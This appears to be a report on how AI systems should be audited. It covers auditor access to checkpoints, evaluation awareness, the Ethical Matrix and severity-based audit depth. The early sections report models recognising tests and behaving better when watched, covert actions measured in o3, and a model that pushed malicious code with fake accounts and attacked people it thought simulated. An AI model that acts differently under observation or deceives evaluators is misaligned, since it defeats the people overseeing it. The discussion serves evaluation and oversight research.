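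A developer can also prepare for inspection by training a set of features for each release and giving outside evaluators the same tools that its own staff use. Apollo asks for this kind of equal access. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and recommends that developers design their systems to preserve such means of oversight. The developer pays for the computing and the staff, but tools that run only during audits don't slow the product down for users.

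### Checkpoints and versions without safety training

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training. An auditor with several checkpoints can see how the model changed as well as how it ended up.

Suppose a model cheats in 20% of tests before safety training and 2% afterwards. If it recognised tests equally often before and after, the training probably reduced cheating. If its recognition rate rose from 10% to 80%, the model may partly have learned to avoid cheating when it recognises a test. An auditor with access only to the finished model can't tell which happened.

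Anthropic and the UK institute still disagree about why newer models behaved better in the same kind of test after the Mythos 5 incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) lists improved training and awareness of the evaluation as possible explanations.

Versions of the model with little or no safety training let auditors get past refusals, and Apollo argues that they might also expose tendencies towards deception or power-seeking that safety training has suppressed but not removed. An auditor who suspects cherry-picking could also compare the model the developer chose with those it trained and rejected.

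Auditors can't rely on early versions of a model alone. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo tested early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 and found so much awareness of testing that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Keeping checkpoints for auditors doesn't affect the released model's performance, and storage is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so a hundred checkpoints would take up 200 terabytes and cost about $4,000 per month at a monthly rate of 2 cents per gigabyte. Theft is a more serious concern, because someone could steal a checkpoint that lacks safety training and use it to harm people with no connection to the company.

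### When the model recognises the test

Auditors usually want test results to predict how a model will behave in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that prediction. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

The highest recent figure comes from the research behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2. As 凤凰网 reports, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Several recent figures measure quite different things:

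| Model | What the figure measures | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Correctly identified tests | 80% | O'Brien |
| Opus 4.6 | Disclosed that it thought it was in a test | 2.3% | O'Brien |
| Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of awareness tied to a concrete choice | 43% | cheema |
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered whether it was in a test | 96% | 凤凰网 |

The two figures for Mythos 5.2 are compatible because a model can wonder whether it is in a test, decide that it isn't, and carry on as usual. For the 43%, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested had affected the model's behavior, and Anthropic counted scores of 6 or more. The same measure gave 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The figures for Opus 4.6 are worrying in another way, because it identified more tests than its predecessor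 (up from 72%) but disclosed its awareness less often (down from 11%).

A little algebra shows why a high rate is a problem even when the test results are good. Let $r$ be the share of test runs in which the model misbehaves and $p$ the share in which it recognises the test. It misbehaves at rate $a$ when it recognises the test and at rate $u$ when it doesn't. Then

$$r = pa + (1-p)u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \le \frac{r}{1-p}$$

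The auditor cares most about $u$, the rate of misbehaviour in tests the model doesn't recognise, because it is probably closest to the rate in real use. Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of test runs. If it recognises 43% of tests, $u$ is at most about 3.5%. If it recognises 96%, $u$ could be as high as 50%, so the 2% result rules out very little. These limits assume the worst case, in which the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. They also count considering the possibility of a test as recognising it, which overstates how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests.

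If $a$ and $u$ are equal, awareness does no harm, so auditors need to know the size of its effect as well as the rate of awareness. Anthropic asks for this equality in its published constitution for Claude, where it tells the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 includes little or nothing about the effect's size or direction.

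Experiments can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In one that Apollo Research describes, researchers edited o3's written reasoning. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. However, the company's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

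A model's belief that a situation is simulated can also make it behave worse. This may have happened when Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thought the situation was simulated. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by saying that the model was only playing along.

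Developers and auditors have several ways to deal with models recognising tests, none of them complete. Auditors can measure how obvious each test is and replace the most obvious ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers an open tool for this, which scores both how well models recognise tests and how recognisable each benchmark is. Tests can also be built from real system prompts and codebases, as Kissane and colleagues did. Auditors can also repeat the o3 experiment on other models, or suppress a model's internal representations of being tested, but both need more than black-box access. Apollo wants developers that use such techniques internally to give outside evaluators equivalent access. Most of this burden falls on the developer, which has to spend engineering time and expose its internals.

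Auditors can also watch the model in real use. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says auditors have to sample a model when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, objects that random samples of conversations don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both have a point, and auditors deciding whether a model is safe to release have no real use to sample yet. After release, sampling means reading the conversations of people who may never have agreed to take part in an audit, which reduces their privacy.

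## How is the worst plausible harm to people identified?

One way to decide whether a system needs an intensive audit is to ask, before deployment, what it could do to the people it might hurt most. The consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) does this with a table called the Ethical Matrix, in which each row is a group of stakeholders and each column is a concern.

### The Ethical Matrix

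The bioethicist Ben Mepham introduced the ethical matrix in 1994 for judging new food and farming technologies. *Ethical Matrix Manual* (Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006) gives it three standard columns: wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. Schroeder and Palmer trace these to a well-known set of four principles in medical ethics. Mepham kept autonomy and justice (as fairness), and merged the duties to do good and to avoid harm into wellbeing. In a matrix about a hormone that raises milk yields, the rows were farmers, consumers, dairy cows and wildlife. Because the cows had their own row, someone had to consider them even though they couldn't take part in the discussion.

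Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who founded ORCAA, adapted the matrix to AI with H. Gunn in a 2020 book chapter. In ORCAA's version, the stakeholders themselves supply the columns. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement to a US Senate forum, O'Neil (2023) says an audit starts with the question "For whom could this fail?" The auditors choose a single use of the system, then ask each group how the system could fail or succeed for them and how exactly a failure would hurt. They then measure the concerns and decide which are most urgent.

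MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, which O'Neil co-wrote, gives the example of a payments company whose algorithm blocks suspicious transactions and freezes the customer's account. A false alarm is a major problem for the customer and a moderate worry for the company. A missed fraud hurts the company but doesn't concern honest customers. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. Auditors colour the cell for each failure and group red if the failure could gravely harm that group or break a hard constraint such as a law, yellow if it raises some ethical worry, and green if it raises none.

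ORCAA used the matrix in 2020 to audit HireVue, whose software scored job applicants on recorded interviews and games. The auditors examined a use in which the employer rejected the lowest-ranked applicants. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), they asked which concerns would be a "dealbreaker" for some stakeholder. One concern was that the format might put some applicants at a disadvantage. The software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. Those applicants may not do better as a result, since software now scores answers that a person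 used to score.

ORCAA looked at only one use of HireVue's products and accepted the company's word that it had made the promised fixes. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports that Zuloaga of HireVue was struck by how many types of people the auditors sought out. ORCAA's report names a client, a researcher and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates, but no individual applicants.

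Colorado's insurance regulator had less choice about which rows to include, because a 2021 state law forbids insurers from using algorithms that discriminate unfairly by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Each protected group got a row. This avoids a lot of argument, but the law doesn't list income, so poor people have no row.

### What makes a harm severe

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer a widely applicable definition of severity. The commentary on Principle 14, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, defines severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character", meaning how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be undone. ORCAA also counts likelihood as part of severity.

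People easily confuse reversing a decision with undoing its harm. In August 2020 the UK government used an algorithm to predict the grades of students whose exams it had cancelled. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham et al., 2023) recounts that 40% of students got lower grades than expected and that poorer students suffered disproportionately. The government soon withdrew the grades, but students were already scrambling for university places. An auditor who asked only whether the government could reverse the decision would have underrated the harm.

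A rating scale needs levels that people outside the field can apply. The Australian government's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes five levels, from insignificant to severe. For access to public services, an insignificant harm is a brief inconvenience that staff quickly resolve, while a minor one creates short-term barriers for some people.

The UN commentary also says that some small companies can have severe impacts and must take corresponding measures regardless of their size. The Illinois audit requirement doesn't follow this principle, because it exempts developers with lower revenue even if their models could cause severe harm.

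### What counts as plausible

Anyone with enough imagination can describe a catastrophe for any system, so a rating needs a filter. A reasonable one admits a failure if it passes at least one of these tests:

- Someone can write down a known causal path from the system's output to the injury.
- A similar system has already caused a similar harm.
- Experts who have examined a proposed path judge that they can't exclude it.

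UK emergency planners use a comparable filter called the "reasonable worst-case scenario". Under guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk", supported by evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes it as the worst plausible version of a risk after planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, planners assume that half the population falls ill, but acknowledge that the true share could be higher or lower. Panels from industry, local areas, charities and universities then challenge the assessments. According to the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), such a scenario isn't a prediction of what is most likely to happen.

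The British filter is stricter than the three tests above because it removes highly unlikely extremes. The third test, "experts can't exclude it", could let in almost anything. To guard against this, the experts should write out each step of the path to harm, name the step they can't rule out, and say what evidence would rule it out. Planners also score each scenario's likelihood separately, from below 0.2% to above 25%, though whether an auditor should do the same is a separate question.

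The precedent test is hard to apply because no two systems are identical. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) introduces a tool that searches 2,034 recorded incidents for those most relevant to a new product. It scores each incident on the features it shares with the product, such as the technology or the type of user, and on how similar their descriptions are. An incident from another field can be a good precedent if the failure works in the same way. If the new product has safeguards that the old one lacked, an incident can be a poor precedent even when both products use the same technology.

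A language model rated the tool's suggestions above those of a generic baseline in 86.2% of comparisons, and the researchers checked a sample of these comparisons against human judgement. But the relevance ratings used to train the tool also came from another language model. The result is decent evidence that the tool finds incidents worth reading, but it does little to show that those incidents would recur in the new product.

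### The maximum rule

Once the groups and plausible failures are on the table, a simple proposal for setting the depth of an audit is to use the worst cell:

$$R = \max_{g,f} S(g,f)$$

Here $g$ runs over the affected groups, $f$ over the plausible failures, and $S(g,f)$ is the severity of failure $f$ for group $g$. The higher $R$ is, the deeper the audit. The UK register similarly bases each risk's impact score on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, such as human welfare and the economy.

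The following example is invented. A welfare agency pays a benefit to 12,000 people and uses AI to score their claims for fraud. A high score stops the payments until a caseworker reviews the claim. The agency rates harms on this scale:

| Score | Harm to a person in the group |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, or too small to notice |
| 1 | A nuisance or small loss |
| 2 | A serious loss that compensation can make good |
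| 3 | A grave harm that compensation can only partly make good |
| 4 | Death, or another grave harm that nothing can make good |

If a harm scoring at least 1 affects more than 10,000 people, its score rises by one, up to a maximum of 4. The scale therefore covers all three parts of severity, but a small number of victims never lowers a score.

| Group | Honest claimants flagged | Fraud missed | Claimants' files leaked |
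|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 claimants without savings | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 9,000 claimants with savings | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 200 caseworkers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 million taxpayers | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Claimants with savings can live on them until the agency pays what it owes, but those without may be unable to buy food or heating, and some could die before the review. This causal path is enough to make the failure plausible. The failure also has a precedent in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Missed fraud costs each taxpayer little, but it affects more than 10,000 of them, so its score rises from 1 to 2.

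The twelve scores add up to 15, so the average is 1.25, not much worse than a nuisance, but the maximum is 4. An agency that used the average might order a document review, while one that used the maximum would want an auditor to test the model on poor claimants and check how quickly a person reviews each flag.

Weighting the average by the size of each group makes matters worse. In the column for wrongly flagged claimants, the weighted average is

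$$\frac{3{,}000 \times 4 + 9{,}000 \times 2 + 200 \times 1 + 2{,}000{,}000 \times 0}{2{,}012{,}200} \approx 0.015$$

The agency could also lower the simple average by adding groups that the system can't hurt. Two extra rows of zeros would bring it down to 15/18 = 0.83. The maximum would stay at 4, because adding a row can't lower it. Using the maximum therefore removes one reason for an agency to pad the table.

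Mepham and colleagues call adding up the cells of a matrix "a serious misuse", because the scores are imprecise and the cells don't carry equal weight. Their objection applies less strongly to the maximum. An average treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, while the maximum requires only that a 4 in any row is worse than a 3 in any other, though people can still dispute that order. Mepham and colleagues also insist that no matrix can replace ethical judgement. $R$ guides how closely to examine the system but doesn't settle whether the agency should use it.

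The filter excludes harms the system cannot cause. Emptying claimants' bank accounts would deserve a high score, but this software only produces a number and has no connection to any bank, so that failure passes none of the tests. The agency would have to add a column if it later replaced the software with an AI agent that could move money.

### Other proposals that scale scrutiny to harm

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for the Council of Europe, has a project team start by answering questions about its system and where it will be used. The answers generate a report with a provisional risk level, which guides how much assurance and consultation the project needs. The team and the affected people then assess together how severe the possible harms would be.

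SCSP (2023), a framework from a US think tank and Johns Hopkins University, proposes focusing regulation on "highly consequential" uses, chosen by their potential for harm rather than from a fixed list of technologies. AIGI (2025), the record of an Oxford meeting on AI governance, recommends sorting systems into risk tiers, each with matching safeguards. It also recommends that developers repeat this process from before training until after deployment.

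Leslie and colleagues and AIGI both consider how likely a harm is as well as how severe it would be. The maximum rule uses likelihood only to filter out implausible harms, so it would require a deep audit for some systems that their frameworks would treat more lightly.

### How well do people foresee harms?

The maximum rule depends on a good list of harms, and developers' own lists seem to be poor. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe models on the Hugging Face website. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. Most of them still contained the template's request to fill in the details.

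Rao and colleagues then compared the risks in the remaining cards with 869 real incidents and with a repository of risks identified by researchers. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents, but developers and researchers both paid them too little attention. Developers better covered bias, safety and technical limitations, which together accounted for over half of the recorded harms. Researchers concentrated on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. The comparison isn't entirely fair to developers, because a model card describes a model before anyone knows its uses and many authors are hobbyists. The incidents also come from media reports, which probably cover scams and fakes more than failures that are harder to notice.

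Other people can add harms to the list. Buçinca and colleagues automated the Ethical Matrix for five hypothetical uses of AI, including hiring, lending and disease diagnosis. For each cell of the matrix, their tool wrote a short scene, such as one where the reader is a qualified applicant rejected by the system. Then 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, an early language model, described the harm the failure might cause. Of the 4,113 answers, only 7% were nonsense or didn't describe a harm.

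In the hiring case, the crowd named an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per group and GPT-3 named 10.9. Together they named 13.6. Part of that gain must come from having twice as many answers, but in the other four cases the crowd and the model also named significantly different mixes of harms. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they believed they would have missed. Some warned that the tool replaces thinking up harms with reading through a long list of them.

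The way people discuss a system matters too. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared a control group with people who read stories about a system and people who also discussed the stories interactively. In the control group, 79% of the harms fell into three categories: health, loss of services and privacy. The study measured variety with Shannon entropy,

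$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers naming harm type $i$. It was 2.329 for the control group, 2.927 with stories alone and 3.701 with discussion. Since $2^H$ is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy, the groups covered the equivalent of about 5, 8 and 13 types out of a possible 17. Political harms and technology-assisted violence came up only in the discussions. A wider list isn't necessarily a more accurate one, because nobody can check these harms against what a hypothetical system went on to do.

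None of this fully shows whether affected people name harms that developers miss. The crowd workers weren't chosen because AI had affected them, and only 15% of those who answered the question said that it had hurt them. Tang and colleagues' study comes a little closer to showing this. Their tool originally compared products and incidents on eight features, including intended users but not the vulnerable groups a product might affect. After 21 people had tried it, the researchers added 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. But the people who tried it were users familiar with AI, not necessarily people the products would harm.

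A direct test would be to ask a system's developers and the people subject to it to list harms separately, then compare both lists with what happened after deployment. Until someone runs this test, the case for consulting affected people rests mainly on examples like the HireVue audit and on the reasonable assumption that people know their own circumstances, as a claimant knows what happens at home when a payment is three weeks late.

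### How far do raters agree?

Agreement on the type of harm doesn't guarantee agreement on its severity. Rao and colleagues found that their language model matched human labels for 84% of 50 sampled risks, but the labels were categories such as misinformation. Two people could both call a wrongly stopped payment a financial harm, yet one could score its severity 2 and the other 4. Dataiku's *Algorithmic Stakeholders*, a post by a co-author of the 2020 chapter, says that the cell-by-cell conversations are subjective and would probably go differently with other stakeholders.

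Disagreement is a particular problem for the maximum rule, because one exaggerated score decides the result. Suppose that no cell in the welfare table deserves a 4, but that each has a 5% chance of getting one by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false 4 among the twelve cells is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

Using the middle score from three independent raters would reduce this to about 8%. But it would let two people who have never lived on benefits outvote one who has. A lone high score may be an error, or it may come from the only rater who knows about the problem.

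The Delphi method, in which experts rate something over several rounds and can revise their answers, is a better way to handle this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used it with 272 experts and argues that the rounds reduce disagreement caused by misunderstood definitions or hasty reasoning. In an audit, anyone who gives a 4 could explain to the others how the harm could come about before a final rating. If they still disagree, the cautious choice is to keep the 4, since a mistake would lead to an unnecessarily deep audit.

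### Who and what the table leaves out

Whoever draws up the rows has a lot of influence over the result. *ECHO* (2025) notes that methods for identifying harms often rely on experts, who may know little about the lives of the people a system affects. In the framework of Leslie and colleagues, a team uses a preliminary analysis to help decide how widely to consult, so a team that overlooks a group at the start may conclude that it needs little consultation. Leslie and colleagues try to correct for this by having the people consulted revisit the analysis.

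Suppose the welfare agency consults a women's refuge, whose staff point out that some claimants are hiding from violent former partners and that a leaked address could get one of them killed. The leak now scores 4 for a group the agency hadn't listed. $R$ was already 4, so the depth of the audit doesn't change, but the auditor now has to find out who can see addresses. An agency that kept only the final number would lose this information.

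Nobody will think of every harm, and $R$ is the maximum over only the cells somebody thought of, so it is at best a lower bound on the worst harm the system could do. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* acknowledges the same limit for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and recommends continuous monitoring alongside it. It also treats the matrix as a document to be kept up to date, so the agency should rate the system again after a serious complaint, a change of use or an incident at a similar agency.

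### Harms spread over many people

If a new online form wastes ten minutes for each of five million people, the total is about 833,000 hours, or 95 years. On the scale above, this harm scores 1 for the nuisance and 1 more for the number of people. No amount of wasted time could reach a 4. Many people would accept that limit for a slow form, but they might not accept it for a system that slightly weakens millions of people's job prospects or trust in elections.

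Incident records have a similar limitation. The severity scale in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates individual incidents, so it doesn't capture harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. British planners deal with this problem by assessing sudden emergencies with one method and chronic risks, which erode security or a way of life over years, with another. They count the evolving impact of AI among the chronic risks.

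A partial remedy is to give the public as a whole its own row in the matrix and ask what the accumulated effect would do to it. A version of the matrix for Norwegian fisheries had rows for society and for future generations. With such a row, raters at least consider the harm, although they will probably find "damage to trust in elections" harder to score than a missed rent payment.

### Systems with no fixed use

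Each matrix covers one use of a system, and a general-purpose model has thousands. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends auditing one use at a time, starting where the stakes are highest. Its example is Tessa, a chatbot on the US National Eating Disorders Association's website. The association withdrew Tessa in 2023 after it gave dieting advice that could harm people with eating disorders. The article sketches a matrix with a red cell for visitors who have an eating disorder, and argues that such an audit could have avoided the failure. That is plausible, but the sketch was made after the failure and relies on imagined stakeholder concerns rather than interviews.

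The association had bought Tessa from another company, X2AI, which customised its product for the purpose. A deployer like this knows who will use the system and can fill in the rows. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't. It could in principle take the maximum over all plausible uses $u$:

$$R_{\text{model}} = \max_u R_u$$

But a highly capable model will almost certainly have some use that scores 4, perhaps one involving an attacker who wouldn't be invited to a workshop, so every frontier model would get the top rating. That may be right, but it wouldn't help an auditor choose between models or decide what to test first.

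It makes more sense for each deployer to rate its own use and for the developer to rate the harms that no single deployer could prevent, such as help with a cyberattack. For risks where numerical estimates are too uncertain, AIGI recommends working systematically through scenarios and stating the level of risk clearly. The developer would still have to re-rate the model whenever its abilities changed, because a path to harm that experts could rule out for last year's model may be possible with this year's.

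## Should severity alone decide how deeply a system is audited?

Under the maximum rule, the worst plausible harm to any group sets the depth of an audit, however unlikely that harm is. Many risk assessors would instead calculate expected harm. They multiply the severity of each possible harm, $s_i$, by its probability, $p_i$, and add up the results:

$$E = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

The two rules can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose a regulator can carry out only one deep audit this year and must choose between two systems.

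| | Chance of the harm per year | Severity | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, which controls drug pumps in a hospital | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| System B, which sometimes cancels valid parking permits | 1 in 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

The auditors go to A under the maximum rule and to B under expected harm. Expected harm also needs more precise numbers, since it treats A's harm as exactly 200 times as bad as B's. Scores that only rank harms, like the welfare agency's, are too coarse for that.

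### Reasons to put severity first

The probabilities for a new system are usually guesses, and a modest error can change the ranking. A's expected harm exceeds B's if the chance of A's harm is above 1 in 2,000, only five times the estimate. To be 95% confident that the chance is lower than that, the regulator would need about 6,000 years of operation without the harm, for example from 6,000 hospitals that each ran the system for a year, and no new system has such a record. B's risk is much easier to estimate, because 30 towns using it for a year would have about three incidents in total.

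Even 6,000 hospitals might not be enough. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that engineers can measure failure rates for hardware because parts break at random. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from design flaws and recur whenever the same conditions do. Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so 6,000 hospitals with similar patients are not 6,000 independent tests. If an unusual condition reached all the hospitals at once, the copies could also fail together.

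Developers also have a reason to understate probabilities. If A's developer wants a lighter audit, it can claim that the chance is 1 in 100,000, which cuts the expected harm to 0.01, and nobody has the data to refute this. Under the maximum rule it would have to argue that the harm isn't plausible at all. It could also understate the severity, but an outsider can more easily check what an overdose does to a patient than how often the pump will give one.

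The last reason is about fairness and would apply even if everybody knew the probabilities. Suppose a system kills one person, a harm of 1,000, and gives 200,000 others a small convenience worth 0.01 each. The total benefit is 2,000, twice the harm, but the person who died gets none of it. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people should judge social institutions by how they treat whoever is worst off, partly to rule out trades like this.

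### Reasons to count probability

The economist John Harsanyi's classic attack on Rawls's argument targets maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it requires a flight that might crash. The worst outcome in New York is a poor job and the worst outcome in Chicago is death, so maximin requires the person to stay in New York, however safe the plane is. For the same reason, they could never cross a street. Harsanyi thinks it is extremely irrational to let a very unlikely event decide everything.

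Another of his examples is closer to the regulator's problem. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Helping the worst-off person means treating the second, although the drug would do far more good for the first. Audits are scarce too. If an audit could halve the chance of harm from either system, it would reduce expected harm by 0.05 a year at A and 0.25 at B. On these numbers, auditing A gives up most of the harm reduction the audit could achieve.

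Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome is and pay too little attention to its likelihood, which can push governments into costly regulation for little gain. Requiring assessors to disregard probability would make this tendency official policy. However, Sunstein accepts that people who can't assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case.

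Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible serious harm without waiting for proof. The strong version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Because precautions carry risks too, this version can forbid both acting and not acting. For example, a stricter limit on arsenic in US drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually. Expensive rules make people poorer, and poverty harms health. On one disputed estimate, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to a death, so the rule could have caused nearly 30 deaths a year.

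Sunstein also points out that precautions can deprive people of benefits. Long testing of a new medicine protects patients from side effects, but some patients may die while they wait for it. Delaying an AI tool that detects cancer raises the same problem. The maximum rule leaves out the people a delay would hurt, unless someone lists not deploying the tool as a failure and scores that too.

A further problem is specific to ratings like those in the Ethical Matrix, which depend on the most severe failure a team imagines. A team that spends a week imagining failures will rate a system at least as high as it would have after an hour, so a careful developer may get a worse rating than a careless one.

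### When is worst-case reasoning justified?

Defenders of precaution don't usually recommend maximin for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on Rawls, limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out:

1. Nobody knows the likelihoods, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
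3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

The Chicago job fails the first two conditions. Airlines have good accident statistics, and the person wants the better job very much.

These conditions also help answer the charge of paralysis. They limit the rule to unacceptable outcomes, and the encyclopedia notes that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equally balanced. But Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, objects that the second condition makes the rule close to trivial, because anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if it cost almost nothing. In real disputes, precaution is expensive. Sunstein does reject the common complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because that complaint relies on known probabilities and the rule is meant for cases where people have none. He thinks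 such cases are real but rare, and that experts can more often give at least a range of probabilities.

The fourth condition addresses the worry about overactive imaginations, and Hopster reports that scholars on all sides of the debate accept some version of it. But severity never decides the depth of an audit alone, because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic involves a rough judgement about its probability, as does applying the plausibility filter in the maximum rule.

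*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is that people don't know the probabilities. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when people do know them. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, develops the second reason into a compromise between the two rules. A cautious person can replace the probability $p$ of doing better than the worst outcome with a smaller number, such as $p^2$, which leaves more weight for the worst outcome. For a system with a single possible harm of severity $s$ and probability $q$, the weighted harm is then

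$$s\left(1-(1-q)^k\right)$$

where $k=1$ gives ordinary expected harm and a larger $k$ means more caution. With $k=2$, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.95, so B still comes first. A overtakes B only when $k$ reaches about 50. Someone that cautious would treat B's 1-in-10 chance as 99.5% certain, which is hard to call reasonable.

So caution alone does little to justify auditing A first, and most of the justification has to come from doubt about the figure of 1 in 10,000. Buchak also argues that people who choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. That applies well to a hospital's patients, who didn't choose the software. But Buchak's method still counts every outcome, including the benefits lost through precaution.

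### Scrutiny and prohibition

Most objections to worst-case reasoning apply more strongly to bans than to audits. A traveller who worries about flying to Chicago for a job can ask whether someone has inspected the plane. An inspection takes some money and time, but refusing to fly means losing the job.

A small invented example shows the difference. In the first pair of choices, a regulator decides how deeply to audit a system that may have a fatal flaw, and a deep audit always finds the flaw in time to fix it. In the second pair, the regulator can only ban the system or allow it as it is. "Regret" is the gap between a choice's result and the best result available in the same situation.

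| Choice | Result if there is a flaw | Result if there is no flaw | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep audit | −5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Light audit | −1,001 | −1 | −1,001 | 996 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Allow | −1,000 | +3,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Maximin favours the deep audit and the ban. A rival rule, minimax regret, picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, and so gives some weight to lost benefits. It also favours the deep audit, but it would allow the system. Neither rule uses probabilities. So a regulator who doubts maximin can still have good reason to order a deep audit because the possible harm is severe.

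Gardiner's second condition leads to a similar result. An audit meets it whenever the fee and the delay are small compared with what could go wrong. A ban often doesn't, because it gives up all the benefits the system could have provided.

Audits also produce evidence, which bans usually don't. According to the encyclopedia, Alan Randall proposes that regulators should require less evidence of danger before taking a measure likely to reveal more about it. An audit may turn a guess about A into a reasonable estimate, and the regulator can then use expected harm to decide what to do next.

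A range of probabilities may be enough to justify the audit. Sunstein recommends "breakeven analysis", which means checking whether a measure is worth its cost anywhere in the range. Suppose experts agree only that the chance of A's harm lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is between 0.01 and 1, so they can't tell whether A is worse than B. But an audit that halves the chance prevents at least 0.005 of expected harm a year, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that.

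This argument has limits. If the law requires a deep audit before release and there are no qualified auditors, the requirement amounts to a ban until there are. People could also die waiting for a cancer detector to complete a four-month audit. A sensible compromise is to let severity determine the depth of an audit, and likelihood its urgency and frequency. Auditors would examine A thoroughly before release. They would give B a lighter audit but review complaints about it every month, because its incidents are common enough to tally. Where a delay would do serious harm, the regulator could allow limited use while the audit continues.

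### How existing rules combine severity and likelihood

Aviation comes closest to basing audit depth on severity alone. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers assign each piece of software a level based on how its failure could affect the aircraft, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the person who did the work must verify 30 of them. Level D has 26 objectives and Level E has none. Nobody has to estimate how often the software will fail. Engineers consider likelihood when they assess the aircraft's systems, because they must show that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, and they can calculate failure rates for the hardware.

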